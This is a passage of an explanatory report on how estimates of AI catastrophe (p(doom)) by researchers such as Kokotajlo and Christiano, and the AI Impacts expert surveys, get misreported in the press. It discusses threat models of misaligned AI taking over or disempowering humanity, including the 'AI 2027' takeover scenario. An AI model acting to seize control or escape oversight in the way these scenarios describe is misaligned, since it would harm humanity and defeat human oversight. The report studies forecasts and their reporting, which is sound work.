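Kokotajlo's estimate reached the wider public in June 2024, when he helped to organise an open letter about safety at AI companies. According to the New York Post (2024), which credited the New York Times, he estimated a 70% probability that advanced AI will "destroy or severely harm humanity". That figure includes severe harm that people survive, so his estimate for destruction alone could have been anything up to 70%. Anyone who reports 70% as the chance of extinction assumes that he gave no probability to severe harm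 short of extinction.

In March 2026 a site called gentic.news published *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction* (2026), an article labeled "AI-Generated". Its headline also adds a date, "by 2029". The article may be right about the outcome, because it quotes a recent interview in which someone asks Kokotajlo whether he means that all humans would be dead, and he answers, "Correct. Extinction." If that quotation is genuine, he has since used a narrower outcome than the one in the 2024 reports.

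The evidence for the date is much weaker. The period in the text is "approximately five years", which would end in 2031 if counted from March 2026. The quoted exchange contains no date, and the article relies on a social media post about the interview.

In a video in April 2025, Kokotajlo put his estimate at 70 to 80%, so it had not fallen since he left OpenAI. By then he was running the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

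### One person, several probabilities

On the April 2023 podcast, Paul Christiano put the chance of a deadly takeover at 10 to 20% and the chance of "doom" at up to 50-50. The two figures confused people, and within days he wrote a post to separate the questions he had been answering. By "powerful AI" he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, and by "most humans" he meant more than half.

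| What happens | His probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that don't share human values end up governing the world | 22% | 15% from systems that people build, 7% from later systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

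A journalist could truthfully quote 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46% from this list. The rows overlap, so it would be wrong to add them up. Adding the 22% and the 20% to get the chance of a takeover or mass death would count the 11% twice, and the correct total is 31%.

Extinction has no row of its own. It can't be more likely than the death of most humans, so its probability within those ten years is at most 20%. In more than half of the futures that make up the 46%, most people are still alive after the ten years (46 minus 20 leaves 26 points). Christiano also would not say that every death in the second row was "from AI". If AI speeds up the invention of new weapons and people then use them on each other, he would call that something else, though he doubted that the distinction would comfort anyone.

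In the discussion under the post, Christiano added that if nobody made any effort to prevent a takeover, he thought the chance that human-built systems take over would be about 50% instead of 15%. So he had at least two estimates of about 50%, one for takeover in a world where nobody tries to prevent it and one for a much wider set of bad outcomes in the world as he expected it to be.

He warned readers that his estimates deserved "0.5 significant figures", since his answer to the same question might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. By that standard, it is fine to round the 46% to "50-50", but it is a mistake to call it the chance that AI kills everyone.

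Cuthbertson (2023) made roughly that mistake in *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, published in The Independent six days after the post appeared. He wrote that Christiano sees a significant chance that the technology leads to "the destruction of humanity", and gave the 50% figure a paragraph later. But Cuthbertson also quoted Christiano's explanation of the number, which was that many troubles could seem to be about AI simply because they would come soon after people build it.

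The podcast's hosts had picked the other figure. Hoffman's announcement of the episode, *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, gave a 10 to 20% chance that misaligned AI leads to a "catastrophic outcome for the human race", which is milder than most humans dying. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, printed both of Christiano's figures but described them inconsistently. His first paragraph refers to a "non-zero chance" of AI taking control and his second to a "very decent chance" of calamity.

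Christiano later commented on a tweet that gave his probability of AI killing everyone as 50%. He wrote that this was "not really right" because the number referred to humanity irreversibly messing up its future, and added that he generally doesn't know what people mean by p(doom). *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports Christiano's estimates better than Hinton's, since its supplement lists the 20% and the 46% separately, each with its outcome and the ten-year period.

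His September 2026 estimates for a loss of control don't show whether he has become more worried, because they cover a period that starts on a calendar date, while most of the 2023 figures cover one that starts when powerful AI arrives.

### A scenario with a year in its title

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed story about how AI might develop. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described it as a path to AGI by 2027 and "AI takeover by 2030". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The year in the title is therefore when AGI arrives, and the takeover comes up to three years later.

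On the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse" and told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", bringing either a strange utopia or "threatening to kill us all". The introduction leaves out the gap between the AI's arrival and any deaths it might cause. Douthat kept the "may" and the happier alternative, and his wording allows for a machine that threatens people for years before harming them. But a listener who remembers only one date and one outcome from the introduction will remember that AI kills everyone in 2027.

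Writing a scenario is also different from forecasting that its events will happen. Suppose an author thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and, if it arrives by then, a 50% chance of a takeover by 2030. A story in which both happen then has a probability of 20%. The author might still consider it the most likely single story, because every other detailed story could be less likely. Readers therefore can't infer a p(doom) from the plot of "AI 2027", and if 2027 passes without AGI, that will count against its authors only to the extent that they had thought AGI was likely by then.

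The authors publish their timing separately, as medians. A median of 2030 for AGI means that the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before that point as after it. According to Timewell, a Japanese site that compared the project's publications with later coverage, the authors' medians moved slightly later after they adjusted for outside factors, and co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2030. A headline announcing that they had postponed doomsday would turn a forecast about what AI can do into one about catastrophe. A later arrival may well make a catastrophe less likely, by giving people more time to prepare, but the authors would have to estimate by how much.

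Timewell also came across a claim that events are moving at 70 to 90% of the speed described in "AI 2027", but could not find it in the project's own materials and left it out of the analysis.

In July 2026 the project published "AI 2040 Plan A". It is a recommendation, so 2040, like 2027 before it, is not a date for the end of the world, though some people will probably read it as one.

### What tables of p(doom) leave out

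Tables make all these problems worse, because a cell holds little more than a number. In the essay where she changed Hubinger's decade to "by 2030", Shendruk lists p(doom) figures for five people. Sam Altman of OpenAI has ">0%", Amodei 10 to 25%, Musk 10 to 30%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety ">80%" and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ">95%". The table has no column for outcomes, horizons or dates. Just above it, Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, so she in effect attributes an extinction estimate to all five, including Amodei. Altman's figure would fit anyone who thinks catastrophe is possible.

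Shendruk takes the wide spread of such numbers as a sign that people made them up, but some of the spread exists because they were answering different questions. She later makes a better argument, citing a 2022 exercise in which all participants estimated the chance of the same event, extinction caused by AI by 2100. In nearly every group, their answers still ranged from 0 to about 75%, so differences in the question can't explain all of the spread.

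The people who keep longer lists know about the weakness. PauseAI warns visitors that definitions differ and that the time horizon "is often not specified". Its list also includes ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, ranked between Yudkowsky and Hendrycks, which carry about an 84% chance of death if the player spins the cylinder each time. But several of the experts were including futures that people survive. AI Impacts notes that many of the people in its own table called their estimates quick and rough, or said that they vary from day to day.

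A volunteer-edited online encyclopedia has a more careful table, with 39 people, a column for dates and footnotes about what some of them meant. Nine entries have no date. Some of the dates are worse than none:

- Amodei appears with 10 to 25%, dated 17 September 2025. On that day he said 25%, and the range is from 2023.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, appears with 5 to 50%, dated May 2025. He gave that answer in 2011, about extinction within a year of human-level AI, and the date in the table is when an editor looked up the page. His words, which *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes under the correct year, were "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate.
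- Christiano appears with 50%. A footnote correctly explains that this covers any irreversible damage to humanity's future, but it then gives him about 20% for "human extinction", where he had written that most humans die.

An older copy of the same table lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at 50%. The editors later changed this to 20%, the probability he gave for a catastrophic outcome. The 50% was probably his estimate of the chance that AI reaches human level within a decade, which was one input to his reasoning.

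Dates matter most when someone's estimate has changed. Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, so an entry for him without a year could be off by a factor of four.

Hubinger may be another such case. In an online discussion, apparently from 2023, one participant wrote that Hubinger "was at 80% about a year ago". The participant was summarizing Hubinger's view and gave neither an outcome nor a time horizon. The 80% may have covered every kind of permanent disaster over any length of time, whereas Hubinger's ">10%" of September 2026 is for extinction by September 2036. A person could hold both views at once, and ">10%" does not exclude 80% in any case. A table listing the two figures together could therefore suggest, without support, that he became far more hopeful after joining Anthropic or that he told the public a much smaller number than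 he believes.

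## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of extinction

The best-known figure for researchers as a group is that half of them see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. It comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Campaigners began quoting the figure in the spring of 2023 and changed it in several ways, and some of the people who then tried to debunk it also made mistakes.

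### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew on researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues split these researchers at random between their own survey and another team's. They emailed everyone in their share whose address they could find, about 4,271 people, and received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

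The full questionnaire is 42 printed pages, far too long for the 15 minutes that AI Impacts told people to expect, so each participant got a random selection of questions. Three of the questionnaire's questions matter here.

One question was about the long run. Participants had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, a rapid rise in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

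To find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts also asked some of them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this, and another estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The response counts below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025.

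| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 149 | 5% | Under 50% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | At least 50% |

AI Impacts reported the 48%, and the two entries below it follow from the medians. "Half of AI researchers" could therefore come from either the 48% or the 10% median for loss of control. None of the three questions was about extinction alone, and none had a time horizon, so an answer of 10% could refer to a catastrophe in 2030 or in 2500.

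The 10% median is odd because the question about control is the narrower of the two. Every catastrophe that comes from failing to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the first can't be more likely than the second. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions. It also suggests that the mention of losing control may have given participants a plausible story to imagine, which tends to make people overestimate an event's probability.

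Chance could easily explain why one median is 5% and another is 10%. People answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. Among the 559 people who answered the long-run question, about 268 gave 10% or more. If roughly a dozen others had done the same, that median would also have been 10%. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "nearly half say at least 10%" both correctly describe the same 559 answers.

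### From 162 answers to "AI researchers"

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, did more than anyone to popularize the claim. In their 2023 talk "The AI Dilemma" (transcribed by The Singju Post), they said that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction through a failure to control AI at 10% or higher. They then asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers had warned of a 10% chance that "everybody goes down".

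They seem to have used the question about control, and they quoted its number correctly. But they described 162 survey participants as "AI researchers" and left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That omission turned an estimate that includes futures in which people survive into an estimate of the chance that everyone dies, which they then illustrated with a plane crash.

The television presenter Lester Holt gave a better version when interviewing the two men for NBC. According to the transcript in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that nearly half of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI could eventually lead to "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". He kept "nearly", "eventually" and the broad outcome, and left out only the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. When asked for his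 own view, Raskin said he didn't know, and then brought up the plane again, this time referring to "the engineers that built the airplane".

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, wrote *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* for Time (Tegmark, 2023). In it, he compared AI to an imaginary asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He wrote that half of AI researchers in a recent survey gave AI the same odds. Later in the article, he repeated the claim about "half of all AI researchers", with only a link to show that it came from a survey. The news site Futurism quoted the first version, which mentions the survey.

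Like Harris and Raskin, Tegmark left out disempowerment, but he also left out the failure of control, so his sentence covers AI causing extinction in any way. The figure he used came from one of the other two questions. On the question closest to his claim, the median of the 149 answers was 5%, and fewer than half were 10% or more.

He has a partial defence, because anyone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI must, to be consistent, see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI in general. But the people who answered the broader question gave slightly lower estimates, and a writer reporting a survey should give people's actual answers, even if they are inconsistent.

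### From "AI researchers" to the people building AI

The survey's participants had published papers at two large conferences, where much of the work has little to do with building anything like superintelligence. This makes them different from the engineers in Harris and Raskin's plane analogy, who had built the particular plane in question.

On 24 March 2023 Harris and Raskin published an op-ed in the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Mollman (2023) summarised it for Fortune in *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*. The op-ed opened with the plane comparison and described the participants as more than 700 academics and "researchers behind the leading A.I. companies". It restored the mention of disempowerment, but its description of the participants gave readers a reason to think that the warning came from inside OpenAI and Google. AI Impacts also lists, among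 the articles that cite its survey, a New York Times piece by David Wallace-Wells headlined "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us".

The survey can't show what people at those companies think, because its only question about employment was "Where do you work?" and the possible answers were industry, academia and other. "Industry" covers a bank's research department as well as OpenAI. In mid-2022 Anthropic was little more than a year old and OpenAI had a few hundred employees, so staff of frontier labs were probably a small minority of the 738. At least one took part, because AI Impacts thanks Julian Schrittwieser, who was then at DeepMind, in its list of participants.

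Readers also made this leap on their own. One commenter on Grace (2023), a blog post that charts every participant's answer to the long-run question, called the results "appalling" and concluded that the researchers knew they might be "the baddies". The commenter then said they were really a few thousand researchers at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Another reader objected that the survey's population was more like "all of aeronautical engineering and also some physicists studying fluid dynamics", and that somebody who runs wind-tunnel simulations for cars would find it strange to be blamed for missiles.

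The second comparison is much closer to the truth than the plane comparison. It also explains how a researcher can put a 10% chance on catastrophe and still go to work with a clear conscience. In a discussion under the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one commenter found it hard to reconcile the lack of visible alarm among machine-learning researchers with the claim that "half of us think" that "our work" has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. But AI Impacts had asked about future AI in general, and many survey respondents may have thought the danger would come from someone else's work.

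This change makes the speakers sound better informed than most of them were, but it is unclear whether it exaggerates the danger. The staff of frontier labs could be more or less worried than the average conference author. If they are more worried, the claim understates their fears. A better way to show that people close to the technology are worried is to name them, as Axios did in September 2026. When critics treated Hubinger's post as a blunder, or as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, Axios pointed out that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had been saying similar things for years.

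### The "4 percent" rebuttal

In May 2023 the Swedish writer Mathias Sundin published an article against the claim. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge recommended it the next day as "worth reading". His recommendation and the article's opening both appear in Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), an entry on a site that collects links.

Sundin's title gives the claim more or less correctly, but his first line changes it to "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", which is false on any reading of the survey. According to Grace, 9% of participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher, up from 3% in 2016.

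His main argument is that only 4 percent answered the question. He divided the 162 people who estimated the risk from losing control by the 4,271 who were invited. The division is correct (3.8%), but the result is a poor measure of how willing people were to answer, because most participants never saw that question.

Suppose a pollster mails 4,000 questionnaires, and a random quarter of them include a question about taxes. If a quarter of all the questionnaires come back, about 250 people will have answered the tax question. That is about 6% of the 4,000 people polled, but only 1,000 of them were asked the question. Among those 1,000, the response rate was about 25%, the same as for the whole poll.

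Grace and colleagues report that more than 90% of the people who saw any given question in the AI Impacts surveys answered it, so fewer than 180 people saw the question that 162 answered. If AI Impacts had asked every participant this question, between 12% and 17% of those invited would probably have answered, depending on how many stayed to the end. The median would probably have been about the same, because AI Impacts assigned questions at random.

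A small group does make the result less precise. For a share near 50%, the usual margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 162 answers and about 4 with 559. Sundin could have made the accurate and still rather striking point that one version of "half of AI researchers" rests on the answers of about 81 people.

He could also have put more weight on the participants who didn't finish. Only 536 of the 738 participants (73%) completed the 2022 survey, and the extinction questions come near the end. Researchers who found the earlier questions silly may have left before reaching them. Grace has since responded to this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, by pointing out that 95% of participants reached the end, but that figure is from the 2023 survey and doesn't address the 2022 dropouts.

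### The people who never replied

A stronger objection is that the 17% who replied may be more worried about AI than the field as a whole, if worried researchers are keener to fill in a survey about it. In theory, the share of everyone invited who would give 10% or more could be as low as about 8% or as high as about 91%, depending on how the roughly 3,500 people who didn't reply would have answered.

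Neither extreme is believable. As a milder case, suppose that researchers who would give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome were twice as likely to reply as the rest, with response rates of about 26% and 13%. Then the 48% among participants would correspond to about 32% of everyone invited. That share would still be uncomfortably high, but it is about a third of researchers rather than half.

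When a reader raised the problem in March 2023, Grace replied that such a bias was possible but probably smaller than people might think. Her invitation had been vague about the subject and didn't mention risk. After the 2016 survey, her team had compared participants with a random sample of people who hadn't replied, and found that the two groups' demographics were not very different. AI Impacts had also offered most participants payment, usually $50, to give them a reason to take part other than wanting to express a view. She doubted that the money had much effect on the response rate, though her 2025 paper reports that payment did increase participation.

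Her best argument is that the invitation was vague, so people couldn't have skipped the survey because of questions they didn't know about. The demographic check is weaker, because two academics of the same age in the same country can disagree completely about AI.

In the 2025 reply, AI Impacts adds some evidence about opinions. To get more replies in 2022, Grace tried several combinations of logos on the invitations, including some from organisations connected with AI safety. All got similar response rates, which suggests that few people took part because they recognised those organisations, although she says this was not a careful experiment. In 2023 she looked separately at participants who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part because they were campaigning about AI risk. Their median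 for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all participants.

This is good evidence that a median of about 5% doesn't just reflect the views of a few worried enthusiasts. It is weaker evidence that half of researchers see at least a 10% risk. In the example with the two response rates, the share giving 10% or more falls from 48% to 32%, while the median stays between zero and 10%. Grace mostly defends the median, but the famous claim is about the share who answer 10% or more, which a modest bias could change by many percentage points.

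### Mitchell's and Dietterich's objections

In a spring 2023 blog post on whether half of AI researchers really believe the claim, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traced it back to the survey and was "not convinced". She was right to doubt the version Harris, Raskin and Tegmark were repeating, since nobody has measured what AI researchers as a whole think. But her doubts give less reason to conclude that only a fringe is worried. For only a tenth of the invited researchers to put the risk at 10% or more, those who did would need to have been about eight times as likely to reply as the others.

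Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the questions. In April 2023 he wrote on Twitter that their wording made it obvious that the organisers did not want an unbiased answer. He later declined to take part in the 2023 survey, and explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said too many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some told participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He thought almost any result from those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

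He is right that the assumption matters. A participant who gives a 70% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, puts the risk from them at 7%. Anyone who quotes the 48% should mention the assumption. But it can't explain the high numbers, because the two questions about extinction or disempowerment did not contain it and their medians were 5% and 10%.

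On average, participants in 2022 gave a combined probability of 50% to the two good outcomes in the long-run question and 31% to the two bad ones. A journalist could also have used these answers to report that AI researchers expect the technology to do more good than harm, and that a quarter of them see no chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Dietterich's other complaint is harder to answer. He doubted that most participants were "performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace largely agrees, calling the forecasts rough estimates that are probably not very reliable. Her evidence about people who had hardly thought about the subject suggests that the sample was not full of activists, but it also means that many of the answers came from people with little to base them on. Those answers are therefore less informed than an aircraft engineer's estimate that a plane has a 10% chance of crashing,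 which is presumably based on examining the plane.

The headline of the Scientific American article makes a stronger claim than the article itself. The headline states as fact that the survey exaggerates the risks, while the line below it says that the survey "may have been biased". Establishing that the survey exaggerates the risks would require knowing how large they are.

### "Researchers say there's a 5% chance"

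AI Impacts released the results of its next survey, with 2,778 participants, in January 2024. This time the most widely quoted number was the median, 5%. Half of the researchers gave 5% or more and half gave 5% or less, with answers spread over a very wide range. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, is typical in making the 5% sound like a figure the researchers had agreed on.

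Gizmodo's first sentence also leaves out disempowerment and confuses the survey's questions. It gives 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but 5% was the median for the other questions. The median for the question about losing control was 10%, as in 2022. Tegmark had made the reverse mistake, giving the narrow question's higher figure as the answer to the broad one. Gizmodo's version made researchers seem less worried.

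The survey also found that 48% of participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Later in the same article, Gizmodo weakened "at least 5%" to "a non-zero possibility of human extinction".

The estimates did not rise during the year of ChatGPT, though readers who first saw the 5% figure that January could easily have thought that researchers had become more frightened. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean, which is more sensitive to a few very worried people, was 9% in 2016, 14% in 2022 and 9% again in 2023. The share giving at least 10%, which is the basis for the "half of AI researchers" claim, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

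Grace, of AI Impacts, writes that shortening the results to a "risk of extinction" may mislead if many participants had other catastrophes in mind, and she sees some evidence that they did. Several participants mentioned such outcomes in their written comments. Her team had deliberately widened the wording because it was interested in any future that amounts to the end of humanity, including ones in which some people are still alive.

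## What surveys and open letters show about lab employees as a group

Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, and Wang called his opening post a common sentiment among her peers. The next day Axios asked why the world is racing toward a technology that "its own builders believe could destroy us". Finding out what the builders believe as a group requires surveying a representative sample of them, and nobody appears to have published such a survey.

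AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. The survey covers what worries employees and how they raise concerns, so it may not produce any probability estimates. Any employee can take part, so people with a grievance will probably be keener to answer. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, includes a plan to ask researchers at the labs whether they would pledge to pause their work under certain conditions. Its author was still looking for feedback on the idea when the proposal came out.

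Another team interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities about AI that automates AI research. The team chose interviewees to get a wide range of opinions. This is a good way to collect arguments, but it can't show how common each opinion is.

### Bensinger's survey and a guess about colleagues

The closest thing to a survey of lab staff dates from May 2021. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research centres passed the questions on to colleagues who studied long-term AI topics. Forty-four people (about 38%) answered.

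Both questions were about the chance that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30% for the chance of this happening as a result of too little technical safety research. The median was 30% and the mean about 40% for the chance of it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

Neither question was about extinction. One participant pointed out that a future far better than the present would still count under the questions' wording if it could have been drastically better. Bensinger would count losing a tenth of humanity's long-run potential as an existential catastrophe, while others in the discussion thought most of it would have to be lost. Reporting his results as the chance that AI kills everyone would therefore be a serious misquotation.

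Nobody who answered gave DeepMind as their employer, though 17 people gave no employer. For OpenAI staff, Bensinger reported a median of 26% and a mean of about 21% on the question about AI systems not doing what was intended. Those figures come from at most 22 people, and probably far fewer, because the 22 also include everyone who named Open Philanthropy or one of the university centres. The respondents already worked on long-term AI topics, so they can't represent OpenAI's engineers in 2021, let alone its much larger staff today.

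The five participants from MIRI were far more worried, with a mean of 80% on the same question. Without them, the overall mean would have been about 35% instead of 40%.

In 2017, Bensinger made a prediction relevant to remarks like Coxon's and Wang's. After talking to a researcher he trusted, he guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved safety problems. In his survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) gave more than 10% on the most similar question. Judging by their other answers, all five MIRI staff were probably among the 11. If so, only 6 of the 14 researchers at the other organisations gave more than 10%.

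He thought that opinions had partly shifted since 2017, but conceded that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. Nineteen people are too few to settle much. But he knew the field well and had taken advice, and he still apparently overestimated how many of his peers shared his concern. People tend to talk most to colleagues who agree with them, so a lab employee could easily make the same mistake about what "everyone" there thinks. An employee could also underestimate concern if worried colleagues keep quiet.

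### Why a similar survey found a median of 10%

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed a similar group in the same year. Their 75 participants' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. For a catastrophe within the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.

The gap between the two surveys is odd, because Clarke and his colleagues defined the outcome more broadly than Bensinger did. Their definition included deliberate misuse of AI and even cases in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. One of the organisers thought their numbers should, if anything, have been higher than Bensinger's.

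This organiser attributed the gap to chance, differences in wording and Bensinger's own role. Respondents who knew Bensinger's views may have shifted their answers towards them, and his survey reached more of his own colleagues. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. Bensinger added that Clarke's team had offered 14 answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

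Bensinger's explanation about MIRI can explain only part of the difference. Even without respondents who worked at MIRI or left their employer blank, the mean answer to his question about unintended behaviour was about 28% and the median was 26%.

The two teams had also approached different organisations. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to a dozen or so nonprofits, funders and academic groups, but not to OpenAI or DeepMind. Their survey is therefore sometimes useful evidence of what safety researchers thought in 2021, but contains almost nothing about people at the companies.

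The discussion of these surveys also touched on Coxon's claim that executives sound calm in public and afraid in private. Bensinger suspected that people shade their public estimates downwards because calling a risk small but worth worrying about makes them sound like sober scientists rather than cranks. Another researcher admitted to giving lower numbers than usual in conversation with people who might be put off by high ones. If the effect were strong, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements do. Bensinger's survey fitted that pattern, but another participant pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower numbers than his. The evidence doesn't settle whether lab staff hide their fears.

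### Fifty-nine guests at a summit

A newer survey comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers asked the guests for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

The question is better than most because it specifies both an outcome and a time horizon. But the outcome includes both extinction and disempowerment, which are very different futures. One guest put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which the guest didn't think would necessarily make the future bad. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future.

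The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, half of the participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or less, and a quarter put it at zero. The wording of the questions explains some of the difference, but selection probably explains more. People who consider the risk negligible rarely build a career on reducing it and don't get invited to such a meeting.

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, encouraged them to read memos promoting some of those ideas, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted the point about selection but replied that many guests had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. The criticism matters less for the 25% figure than for the questions about where to spend money, because the memos promoted ideas about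 spending.

| Survey | Answers | What people estimated | Median | Mean | Frontier-lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future than possible, from too little safety research | 20% | 30% | Some from OpenAI |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | The same, from AI systems not doing what was intended | 30% | 40% | Some from OpenAI |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% | OpenAI and DeepMind not approached |
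| Summit guests, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | No breakdown by employer |

None of these numbers measures what lab employees as a group think. All three surveys went to people who had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, while frontier labs also employ people who design chips, run data centres and sell subscriptions. They are probably less worried than safety researchers, but no one has measured by how much.

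Even a survey of a whole company would need careful reading. Conjecture, an alignment start-up, once polled its staff about the risk of extinction from AI. A commenter advised readers not to let the results change their minds, arguing that organisations attract people who think like their leaders. The commenter recalled that Conjecture's chief executive put the chance of doom at about 90%, and added that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence.

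### More than a thousand signatures

Lab employees have issued at least one public statement as a group, though it gives no probabilities. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement to the US government published on 28 July 2026, the signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI automates AI research. They say that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and ask the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

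The statement does not mention extinction or give a number or a date. Its signatories want the world to be able to slow AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now or say when anyone should.

The list of names grew quickly, so reports with different totals can all be right. A copy saved that evening by akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 signatories. The next day, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) gave a count of 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

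Of the 1,134 people on the saved list, 533 worked at Anthropic (47%), 330 at OpenAI (29%), 191 at Google (17%) and 62 at Meta (5%). The other 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. Almost a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously.

The signature counts don't show whether Anthropic's staff are the most worried, because nobody has published how many people at each company saw the statement and decided not to sign. If 400 of 4,000 employees sign at one company and 200 of 1,000 at another, the second has half as many signatures but twice the rate of support. It is also unclear whom to include in the total for Google, since one signatory is a security officer who serves media companies at Google Cloud, a job far removed from DeepMind's research.

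Signing was also easier at some companies than at others. thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. Employees at those companies risked little by signing and may have felt some pressure to do so. Signing might have taken more courage at a company that had not endorsed the statement.

### Why a signature is not a probability

An engineer who sees only a 3% chance that the world will ever need to slow AI down may still sign an open letter as a precaution. Suppose a colleague who puts the chance at 60% also signs, while a third, who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, refuses because he considers the letter's request far too weak. The signatories would then include the least worried of the three but not the most worried.

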